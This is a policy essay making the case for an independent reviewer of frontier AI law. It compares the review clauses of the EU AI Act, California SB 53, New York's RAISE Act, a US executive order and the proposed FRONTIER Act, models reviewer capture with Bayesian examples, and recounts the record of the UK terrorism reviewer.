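# An independent reviewer for frontier AI law: the case for the office and the record of similar ones

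## What an independent reviewer does, and who reviews frontier AI law today

An independent reviewer is a person or small office that a statute creates to examine how a law works and report on it in public. The reviewer can read secret material and question the officials who use the law, but can only make recommendations, and ministers or legislators decide whether to follow them. Britain has the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (the UK terrorism reviewer). Australia has the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (the Australian monitor), whose remit covers national security law more broadly. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the US privacy board) does similar work on counter-terrorism programmes, but it has several members, while the other two offices have one each.

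Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. Governments have begun to write frontier AI law, meaning statutes and orders that put duties on developers or give the state powers over their models. The public can't see much of the evidence on whether that law works, because a government has classified it or a company treats it as a trade secret. Terrorism law has long had the problem of classified evidence, and an independent reviewer was one response to it. No country appears to have tried this for frontier AI law, so the evidence on whether it would work is indirect. It comes from the existing reviewers' offices, from interviews and surveys, and from what outsiders have so far managed to see inside technology companies.

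### The three parts of the office

The office needs independence from government, access to secrets, and published conclusions.

An independent reviewer works outside the department that administers the law, takes no instructions from it, and keeps the post after an unwelcome report. This independence is a matter of degree. A minister or president usually appoints the reviewer, and public funds pay for the work, so no reviewer is independent in the way a newspaper is.

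After security vetting, the reviewer may read classified material and question the officials who hold it. That access would cover perhaps half of what a reviewer of frontier AI law needs to see. Developers hold the test results on unreleased models, incident logs and internal safety arguments, so the reviewer would also need access to company material.

Publication means that the conclusions, and as much of the reasoning as secrecy allows, go to everyone. A confidential annex can carry the rest.

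A reviewer who lacked any one of these features would duplicate a role that already exists. An academic is independent and publishes, but has not seen the files. A security-cleared adviser has seen the files, but reports only to the minister. A department that publishes an annual report on its own powers has the files, but also has a strong incentive to judge itself favourably.

People also use "independent oversight" to describe many related bodies that do different jobs. A regulator applies the law to companies and can order, license or fine them. An auditor checks a company against a standard, usually for a fee from that company. A verifier is a private body that checks a developer's safety practices against a standard, under licence or for hire. An inspector general works inside a government department or agency and investigates waste, abuse and misconduct there. A parliamentary committee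 is made up of politicians and can call witnesses on almost any subject, but, except for intelligence committees, it mostly works without secret material. A one-off inquiry investigates a particular event, reports, and closes.

Unlike most of these, the reviewer would study how the law itself works. Where a verifier judges whether a developer's safety practices are adequate, the reviewer would ask whether the verifiers the law relies on ever find problems, whether the regulator acts when they do, whether the legal thresholds cover the right models, and whether officials use their secret powers for the purposes the legislature intended.

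### What there is to review in December 2026

The largest piece of frontier AI law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, overseen by an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

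At the federal level, the United States has an executive order and a proposed bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to the strongest models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with bipartisan support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put audits, incident reports and licensed verifiers into federal law. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute.

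Each of these texts has a different answer to the question of who checks whether the law itself is working.

| Law | Who must report on how it works | How often | With what access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | General evaluation by August 2029, then every four years; narrower reports from 2028 | Information from member states and national authorities on request | Yes |
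| California SB 53 | Department of Technology on definitions; Office of Emergency Services on incidents; Attorney General on whistleblowers | Yearly, from January 2027 | Their own files | Reports to the Legislature; incident and whistleblower data only in anonymised, aggregated form |
| New York RAISE Act | The office that supervises developers | Yearly | What that office gathers as supervisor | Annual report |
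| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Government Accountability Office on verifiers; a Commerce Department under secretary on incidents | Yearly | No special right for the Government Accountability Office in its section | Reports to Congress; no duty to publish in those clauses |
| United Kingdom | No statute to review | None | None | None |

Most of these reporters also run the law they report on. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must evaluate its own AI Office by August 2028 and judge whether it has enough powers and resources. A year later, the Commission must complete a general evaluation that considers whether enforcement needs a separate Union agency, which means advising on whether to give up some of its own work. The reports are public, and the Commission must take account of the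 views of Parliament, the Council and others, which is more than most laws on the list require. But the first general evaluation is due five years after the Act entered into force, which is a long time in this field.

The Act establishes a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on enforcement. Its members resemble reviewers in that they must be independent of the developers, take no instructions, and publish their declarations of interest. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model they suspect of posing a risk across the Union, and they can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Their work concerns the models, however, and the Act does not task them with reporting to the public on how well the AI Office enforces the law. They would also be poorly placed to read intelligence material, since the Act leaves national security to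 the member states.

California comes closer to review in one narrow respect. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the Legislature should update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. This is a judgement about the law by a body that does not enforce it. The other two Californian reports are closer to statistics. The Office of Emergency Services will report anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General will do much the same for whistleblower reports. Readers will learn how many incidents the state reviewed, but very little about how well it reviewed them. New York's yearly report will come from the supervising office itself.

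### The FRONTIER Act and its layers of checking

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill would require a "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who would judge whether the framework itself is good enough and report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences.

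Under section 7, the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, would report every year to one House and one Senate committee. The reports would cover how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the AI industry, which pays them, what threatens that independence, and what Congress or the administration should change. Of all the review clauses in these laws and bills, this one comes closest to the work of an independent reviewer. The agency is outside the executive branch and can recommend changes but not order them. It ordinarily publishes its reports and has general powers to obtain records from federal departments, but section 7 does not add a duty to publish or a right to enter the offices of verifiers or developers.

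The remit, however, covers only the market for verifiers. Other parts of the bill would have less review, or none from outside. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly summary of safety incidents, again anonymised and aggregated. The Under Secretary would also review the office's own regulations every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years, and would have to publish the decision on thresholds. An outside reviewer might be expected to notice that the U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the review can only narrow coverage or leave it unchanged. Developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, and if a dangerous model one day falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, this review cannot bring it back under the law.

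The strongest power in the bill belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive every suspension order and a twice-yearly report on the power, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor. A developer could also challenge an order in court. These are serious checks, but they all depend on the Secretary having issued an order. No developer will ask a judge to review a decision not to suspend its model. If the main failure of this emergency power turns out to be that officials use it too late, courts will not see the failure, and Congress will learn of it only if someone with access to the file tells them.

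All this is still a proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB-315, as the intended targets. If the bill passes, Congress might supersede the Californian and New York duties before the first few rounds of reports have shown whether they work.

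### An order that nobody reviews

Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, a good deal is happening in secret, with no provision for outside review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark that the NSA and other agencies develop. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Federal Register text has no clause on review, reporting or publication, and its closing provisions deny anyone a right to enforce it in court. The order also rules out mandatory licensing and relies on developers to come forward, so it gives the state less coercive power than the bill would, which might seem to reduce the need for oversight.

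Events since June make that view harder to hold. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to keep parts of a hacking benchmark secret. Someone with cleared access could say whether those reasons apply to the whole framework or only parts of it, but at present no outsider can do so.

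The independence of the government's own testers is also in question. The Commerce Department's testing body, apparently the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report (*AP sources*, 2026) that the body's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement may or may not be harmless, and it leaves little trace in legal texts.

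In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with nobody equipped to catch errors. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. She also wants published criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Her proposal would improve the testing by adding a second technical check on the benchmark, but the agencies would still make the final decision and judge whether the order as a whole is doing any good.

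### Britain: a tradition of review and no statute

Of the three countries, Britain has the longest tradition of independent review, but it has no frontier AI law to review. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, relies on developers' permission to test frontier models.

Two parliamentary committees have called for that to change. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. After taking evidence on discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, it concluded that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, focused mainly on frontier models. That committee's view is that voluntary cooperation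 does not guarantee that AISI gets access to a model before release, that incidents are disclosed, or that any action follows when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent verification, statutory powers of access and any power to stop a release. Both committees want legislation, but a bill that satisfied one might do little for the other.

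The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea in a BBC interview on 6 December. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he said that a legal duty might lead to Britain losing access to the most advanced models, so testing before release should stay voluntary. He also said that no single country could pass such a law alone, in a race that is largely between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports his further remark that it is not as easy as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for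 AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds has a point about leverage, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes part of it, acknowledging that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. But his argument depends on the prediction that a developer would give up British customers, or AISI's testing, to escape a duty to submit to tests, which may not be true. The EU will provide some evidence, since its Act already binds the same companies, though they have more to lose by leaving Europe's much larger market. The government and the companies hold the facts that would help most, such as how early AISI gets its access and on what conditions.

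Without a statute, a reviewer would have only voluntary arrangements to review. A British reviewer appointed tomorrow could read AISI's agreements with developers, compare the access promised with the access given, and trace what ministers did with the results. This would be useful because it would tell the public how good the access is that Reynolds wants to protect. But the reviewer could not report on whether developers had complied with their duties, or whether officials had overused or underused their powers, because there would be no duties or powers of that kind. A developer who disliked the report could also stop cooperating with the reviewer, and perhaps with AISI too. Parliament could pass a short Act that created the reviewer and put no duty on developers. Such an Act would avoid most of Reynolds's objection, but developers could still withdraw access whenever they liked.

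Existing law would give a reviewer a little more to do. In the autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no need for a bill for its own sake. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought the minister was overstating the position, because training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright and expose a developer to a civil suit, but this falls well short of a ban. The minister was using a reading of the law that practitioners thought wrong to explain why no new law was necessary. Terrorism law has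 an official whose job includes pointing out such errors, but AI law has no equivalent, and in this case the correction came from lawyers a journalist had contacted.

### The office under consideration

In autumn 2026, the human rights committee called for a regulator, the business committee called for statutory powers and independent verification of developers' safety claims, and the Federation of American Scientists piece called for technical assessors. None of these proposals is a design for a reviewer of frontier AI law, so the design has to come from existing review offices in terrorism, national security and privacy.

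On that model, a statute would create the office, name the laws and orders within its remit, and require a report at least once a year. One person or a small board would lead it for a fixed term, with a few technical staff. The reviewer would have cleared access to government files and officials, and a right to see whatever a verifier or government tester sees at a developer. The report would be public, with a confidential annex where necessary, and the government would have to present it to the legislature and answer its recommendations by a deadline. The reviewer could not fine a developer, delay a model or overrule a regulator. Most of these features have a precedent in Britain, Australia or the United States. The right of access to private companies has the weakest precedent, and it is also the feature developers would have most reason to resist.

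## The theoretical case: how a reviewer without powers could matter

An office that cannot fine, license or delay anyone has to work through people who can. A reviewer's report matters if it changes what legislators, ministers, judges or voters believe about a law, so the theoretical case for the office is mostly about information.

Much of the evidence on frontier AI law is secret, so a legislator who suspects that the law is failing has to ask the ministers, officials and developers who hold that evidence, and they have an interest in the answer. They can also cut off her questions by saying that she would think differently if she had seen the evidence. That is sometimes true, but a minister can say it just as easily when the law is bad, so she learns nothing from hearing it. Cameron and Gordon (2021) argue more generally in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that a listener should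 disregard an interested party's report if it would be the same whatever the facts and nobody can verify it.

In his 2014 lecture *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, David Anderson, then the UK terrorism reviewer, argued that ministers cannot answer a security-cleared outsider with "If you had seen what I have seen", because the outsider has seen it. For the same reason, he thought, the reviewer's approval is worth having and their criticism can be devastating. He allowed for one exception, a reviewer who has "gone rogue or gone native".

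His own example shows how this can work without any power to command. In 2011 the British government proposed that courts should hear some civil claims against the state partly in secret, with evidence shown to the judge but not to the claimant. It said some cases could not be tried fairly otherwise. Parliament's human rights committee could not test this claim, so it asked Anderson. The first briefings he received were too thin for him to form a view, and he told the committee so in public, adding that he did not know whether officials were being too cautious or had no evidence. The government then gave him access to seven cases. He read all the secret material, questioned the government's barristers, and concluded that a small category of such cases did exist. On a related claim, about American worries over shared intelligence, the committee described itself as "wholly dependent" on him.

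Anderson's only means of pressure was the embarrassment a public complaint would cause, and that was enough to get access to the files. But if he had been too trusting, nobody on the committee could have noticed.

### Searchlight or veil

Anderson himself warned that review can work as a searchlight but also as a veil that shields a power from other scrutiny. He had in mind a judge who cited a previous reviewer's annual reports when rejecting a challenge to the police power to question travellers at ports.

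This veil effect can occur even when the reviewer is honest, because an approval can go out of date or cover less than people assume. A developer might quote a report that frontier AI law is working well as though it had found the developer's own models safe, when the reviewer may never have examined them. The effect is worse if the reviewer is captured, meaning that the reviewer has drifted towards the interests or outlook of the people under review. How much worse depends on what readers know about the reviewer.

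### What approval and criticism are worth

Suppose there are 200 laws, of which 100 work and 100 fail. Readers cannot tell them apart, so they give each law a 50% chance of working. An independent reviewer approves 90 of the working laws and 20 of the failing ones, and criticises the rest. Of the 110 approved laws, 90 work, so approval should raise a reader's confidence in a law from 50% to 82%. Of the 90 criticised laws, 10 work, so criticism should lower it from 50% to 11%. These figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

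A captured reviewer approves 95 of the working laws and 80 of the failing ones, so 95 of the 175 laws it approves work, as do 5 of the 25 it criticises. Readers who think the reviewer is equally likely to be independent or captured should average the two reviewers' approval rates for each kind of law before doing the same calculation.

| Readers believe the reviewer is | Approves a working law | Approves a failing law | Belief that the law works, after approval | Belief that the law works, after criticism |
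|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Captured | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Equally likely to be either | 92.5% | 50% | 65% | 13% |

Suspicion that a reviewer has been captured weakens its praise far more than its criticism. Approval raises confidence by 32 points when readers fully trust the reviewer, but by only 15 when they think there is an even chance it has been captured. Criticism lowers confidence by 39 points in the first case and 37 in the second. A government that wants a reviewer to reassure the public therefore has a selfish reason to protect the reviewer's independence.

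The veil effect arises when readers misjudge which kind of reviewer they have. Someone who mistakes a captured reviewer for an independent one will be 82% confident in a law after an approval that justifies only 54%, and four out of five failing laws will get that approval. Criticism from a captured reviewer is still credible, but it is rare. The captured reviewer criticises 20 of the failing laws where the independent one criticises 80, so the public loses most of the warnings.

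The idea that criticism from a friendly source carries special weight is old in political science. Randall Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should under some conditions prefer a source with a known leaning. Myers, in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and explained that when a biased adviser unexpectedly objects, the objection is a warning that a neutral adviser could not give. In the table, the independent reviewer's criticism is still more damaging, because the captured reviewer mistakenly criticises five in every hundred working laws. If it made that mistake with only one in a hundred, its criticism would lower belief that the law works to 5%, well below the 11% that follows the independent reviewer's criticism.

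Some evidence suggests that real audiences reason like this. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that in American elections a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat moved readers less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. The differences were small. Unsurprising endorsements shifted voters' preferences by less than 1 percent and surprising ones by up to 3 percent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). However, newspaper readers have often had years to learn which way their paper leans, and few people would know that much about a reviewer of AI law.

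Calvert's theory predicts that criticism from a reviewer who depends on the goodwill of officials and developers will be more believable because it is risky to make. The theory also gives a minister a respectable reason to appoint a sympathiser, whose objections would be the most informative to the minister. This would serve the public less well, because it also wants to know when a law is working. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2007) suggests a compromise. In its model, advisers share the decision maker's goals but start with different opinions about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to look for evidence but a weaker incentive to disclose it, and the best choice is still someone who disagrees at least a little. A mild sceptic of the law might therefore make a better reviewer than a supporter or an opponent.

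### When criticism pays

All these figures assume that a bad reviewer leans towards approval. Some reviewers might instead lean towards criticism because it gets them into the newspapers. Suppose that an attention-seeking reviewer approves only 20% of working laws and 5% of failing ones. The results are roughly the reverse of those under capture. This reviewer's approval raises readers' belief that the law works to 80%, since only a very good law seems to earn it, while criticism lowers that belief only to 46%. If readers think the reviewer is equally likely to be independent or attention-seeking, criticism lowers their belief to 34%, whereas criticism from a trusted reviewer would lower it to 11%. This gives ministers a reason to dismiss a damning report as publicity-seeking, and campaigners a reason to blame a favourable one on capture.

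These suspicions may distort even an honest reviewer's reports. In the table's last row, readers start with a 50% probability that the reviewer is captured. They should raise it to 61% after an approval and lower it to 22% after criticism. Criticism makes the reviewer look independent, whatever the state of the law. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who receives an imperfect signal about which of two equally likely states of the world is true, and reports it to a decision maker who suspects a bias towards one answer. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next time has a reason to give the other answer, even against the evidence. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information, even though she and the decision maker want the same thing.

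Concern for reputation also does some good in Morris's model, because it restrains biased advisers and helps the decision maker find out who is biased. Any of these effects can dominate, depending on the model's parameters. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, even found conditions under which unbiased experts take the stance that looks biased in order to protect their reputation. For a reviewer of frontier AI law, the incentive to find fault might be strong, because the public would seldom learn whether the law had been working, and a needless criticism would be hard to expose.

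### Patrols, alarms and who can see the fire

A legislature could try to monitor the law without a reviewer. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot trouble and complain, and steps in when they do. Fire alarm oversight takes legislators much less time and effort, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress could rely on it without abandoning its duty.

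Fire-alarm oversight depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining. If an agency wrongly passes a dangerous model under a classified test, the people at risk will not know they have anything to complain about. The complaints that do arrive will also tend to come from one side. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on officials who hand out benefits. In it, clients complain about a wrongful refusal but not about a wrongful grant, much as students protest only about grades that are too low. Developers would likewise tell legislators when frontier AI law was too strict, but seldom when it was too lax. Whistleblower protections such as California's help, but they depend on an insider who is willing to take the risk.

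So there is a good case for patrols in this field, and a reviewer could carry them out for legislators who lack the clearance and the time. Patrols might help even if nobody believed the reviewer's report, because officials who expect an outsider to read a file have a reason to take more care over it.

But an alarm works best when the audience can check it. Cameron and Gordon argue that without evidence that voters can easily verify, the accused can dismiss an alarm as fake. A reviewer of secret material often cannot show the evidence, so readers have to rely on the reviewer's reputation. The British government accepted this when it made the review of terrorism law annual in 1984. As Anderson recounts, a Home Office minister, Lord Elton, told Parliament that the post needed "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions".

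The reviewer's dependence on goodwill adds to the difficulty. Anderson wrote that the British reviewer's access rested largely on trust and convention, although in practice reviewers had been given what they needed and could complain to Parliament or the press if refused. If each alarm raised in public makes the next file harder to get, a sensible reviewer will raise one only for serious matters. That keeps legislators from learning to ignore the alarms, but smaller failures may go unreported for years.

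### Capture by interest and by outlook

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to win subsidies, hamper substitutes, fix prices or keep out new rivals. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A few firms gain a great deal from such rules, while each voter loses too little to fight them. A ProMarket essay fifty years later praises the article but calls its most famous line an overclaim. Industries have clearly hated some regulations.

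A reviewer has no coercive power for an industry to capture, which is one argument for keeping the office weak. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a similar argument about AISI, warning that turning it into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. But a reviewer's approval is still valuable to anyone who profits from the law. If a costly licensing scheme kept small rivals out of the market, large developers would want a report that the scheme was working. On Stigler's theory, they and the ministers responsible would try to influence the reviewer by offering or withholding benefits such as access, later employment or, from ministers, reappointment. The theory predicts that a reviewer who needs their goodwill will be least critical on the issues where they have the most to lose.

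Rules on tenure and later employment could limit that kind of pressure. They would do less to prevent what Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls cultural capture, in which overseers come to share an industry's outlook without any bribe or hope of a job. He traces it to overseers' tendency to trust people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which trivial distinctions changed behaviour. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz. These experiments don't show how large the effect is among regulators, and Kwak admits that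 it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy.

Much of this would apply to a reviewer of frontier AI law. Kwak notes that status influences people most when they find it hard to learn about a subject themselves, and the safety of an unreleased model is especially hard for an outsider to judge. The reviewer would spend long hours with intelligence officials and with researchers who know more, earn more and may be likeable. If the theory is right, the reviewer would slowly drift towards their view of what is reasonable, even with secure tenure and a legal right to every file.

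The reviewer's own record would be poor evidence of such a drift, because an annual reviewer mostly reports on the same law. On the figures in the table, a captured reviewer is less than twice as likely as an independent one to approve the same law five times in a row, even if each year's mistakes are independent of the last, because the law may be working. Five approvals in a row for five unrelated laws would be stronger evidence, since they are about ten times as likely from a captured reviewer.

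Anderson thought the surest protection was a part-time post held by someone with an independent profession. Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws* reports that the reviewers in Britain and Australia have all continued to practise as barristers, and describes this as a reminder that they remain outsiders. This arrangement may not work as well for AI, because a barrister can find plenty of clients unconnected to the intelligence services, while an AI expert's outside work would quite likely come from developers. A lawyer would avoid that conflict but would have to rely on other people's technical judgement.

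### What theory leaves open

Each of these theories describes something that could happen, and several could happen in the same office at once, but we can't learn from them how often. The approval rates and the even odds of capture in the worked example are invented. With different numbers, the same arithmetic could show the reviewer to be very useful or nearly worthless. Scholars of oversight have often simply assumed an answer. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes some who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, and others who assume that oversight is enough to deal with the problem.

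Measuring the true rates would require comparing what the reviewer said about each law with an independent verdict on whether it worked, and such verdicts are scarce for secret powers. Influence should be easier to study than accuracy, since recommendations and changes in the law are mostly public. Yet even on influence, Anderson remarked in 2014, after more than 35 years of independent review in Britain, that testing the claims he was making for it would be an interesting piece of research.

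## How the UK terrorism reviewer has changed law and practice

The British office is the oldest of the three, and Australia modelled its own on it. It grew out of the Prevention of Terrorism Act that Parliament passed eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. The Act banned the IRA, let ministers exclude people from Great Britain or Northern Ireland, and gave the police wide powers of arrest and detention. The powers lapsed unless Parliament renewed them, at first every six months. Reassuring the public was part of the reviewer's job before anyone held it. In the renewal debate of March 1977, the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, spoke of the need to give "reassurance and information" to people who did not support the IRA but worried about civil liberties, as Anderson recounts in *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law*, an article based on his 2014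 lecture.

Lord Shackleton carried out the first review in 1978. Earl Jellicoe carried out another in 1983 and complained that the renewal debates had been too short. From 1984 a reviewer reported every year so that Parliament would be better informed, but for two decades the post existed only because ministers chose to fill it. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website, Parliament first gave the post a statutory basis in 2005, to review control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. The Terrorism Act 2006 then extended the duty to review to the main terrorism statutes.

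Lord Carlile, a barrister and former MP, agreed to take the post a few hours before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and kept it for more than nine years. Anderson held it from 2011 to 2017, followed by Max Hill until October 2018 and Jonathan Hall from May 2019. Nobody held the post for about seven months between Hill and Hall. Rupert Jones, a former judge who had sat on the tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services, took over on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

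### A part-time lawyer with a room in the Home Office

The advertisement for Jones's post, the Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), offered £202,800 a year for about 156 days' work, or three days a week. The first term is three years. The reviewer must pass the most thorough level of security vetting and go to the Home Office building to read the more secret papers. The law requires one report a year, on the Terrorism Act 2000. The reviewer chooses which other terrorism statutes to examine and tells ministers which ones by the end of January. Ministers can also commission a report at any time.

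The office has hardly any staff. Anderson began with one outside adviser, the law professor Clive Walker, and some help from a junior official. In *Shades of Independent Review*, Anderson explains that the government shelved a plan for a privacy board in 2015 and gave him an extra budget of £50,000, which he spent on part-time advisers. Even so, the large reports that ministers commissioned crowded out the routine ones. By the time he wrote that chapter, nobody had reported for almost three years on asset freezes or TPIMs (restrictions on terrorism suspects). Nobody had reported at all on two powers that Parliament created in 2015, over suspects' passports and their return from abroad.

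The reviewer also has no statutory power to demand a document. In 2014 Anderson asked the government to consider putting his access to secret material into law, as Australia had done, along with powers to gather information and a time limit for publishing his reports. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, replied in the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2015) that a right of access was unnecessary because reviewers had always received what they asked for. The government also refused to extend his remit to any law so far as it related to counter-terrorism, warning of "an unhelpful precedent".

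Although the reviewer reaches his own conclusions, ministers largely decide when the public can read them, because there is no time limit for publication. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, writes that he delivers each draft in November and expects publication early the next year. But the government published his report on 2022 in November 2024, the one on 2023 in July 2025, and the one on 2024 on 29 April 2026.

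They also have a large say in who becomes the reviewer. Home Office officials held two of the three seats on the panel that assessed candidates in 2026, ministers made the final choice, and any extension of the term depends on "satisfactory appraisals". This is still an improvement on the way Anderson was chosen. Three strangers from the Home Office got into his chambers by pretending to want legal advice, then offered him the job. One of his clients at the time was accused of past links to Osama bin Laden, and Britain had supported freezing that client's assets. The officials knew this and did not seem to mind, which suggests that they were not looking for a compliant candidate.

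Most of the evidence on what the reviewers have achieved comes from the reviewers themselves. Anderson chose his own case studies, and he warned in the later chapter that his remarks aspired "neither to impartiality nor to scholarship". Home secretaries have confirmed parts of the reviewers' account in letters, but a minister who has just taken a new power also gains by saying that an independent reviewer asked for it.

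### Asset freezes and TPIMs

The clearest success concerns the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010, which lets the Treasury freeze the money of people it suspects of terrorism. In his first three years, Anderson made 12 recommendations about the Treasury's procedures, and the Treasury promptly accepted and carried out all of them. He wrote that in technical areas out of the public eye, a reviewer can speak directly to government and government will simply follow the advice. Much of frontier AI law is equally technical, so this kind of influence would be valuable there too. But this example is a poor guide to how ministers respond to recommendations they oppose.

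TPIMs, or Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, were far more contentious. They restrict the movements and contacts of suspects whom the state cannot prosecute or deport. Under the earlier control orders, the Home Secretary could move a suspect to a town up to two or three hours from home. Twenty-three people had to move, and none absconded while living away. The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition dropped relocation when it introduced TPIMs in 2011, and two suspects then vanished, one in 2012 and one in 2013. In March 2014 Anderson recommended tighter geographical limits, new powers over deradicalisation, and a higher standard of proof before the Home Secretary could impose a TPIM. He favoured bringing back relocation only if banning suspects from particular places proved insufficient.

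In August 2014 the official threat level rose, as the wars in Syria and Iraq drew in hundreds of people from Britain. The Prime Minister, the Deputy Prime Minister and the Home Secretary could not agree on whether relocation should return, and on 11 September they asked Anderson. He questioned MI5, the police and the Home Office, reread the open and secret judgments, and answered six days later that it should, because a ban on visiting certain places did nothing to separate a suspect from associates in his own neighbourhood. He added safeguards, including the higher standard of proof and a narrower definition of "terrorism-related activity". Anderson recalls that the government seemed keen to say it had accepted all ten of his recommendations, though it carried out one or two only in part. The changes became law in February 2015.

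The government probably brought back relocation when it did because the threat level had risen. Anderson wrote that it accepted his March proposals only after that rise, when people were demanding action on fighters returning from Syria. His influence is easier to see in the safeguards, which a government in a hurry might not have added unprompted, although he thought some of them would appeal to the Liberal Democrats anyway.

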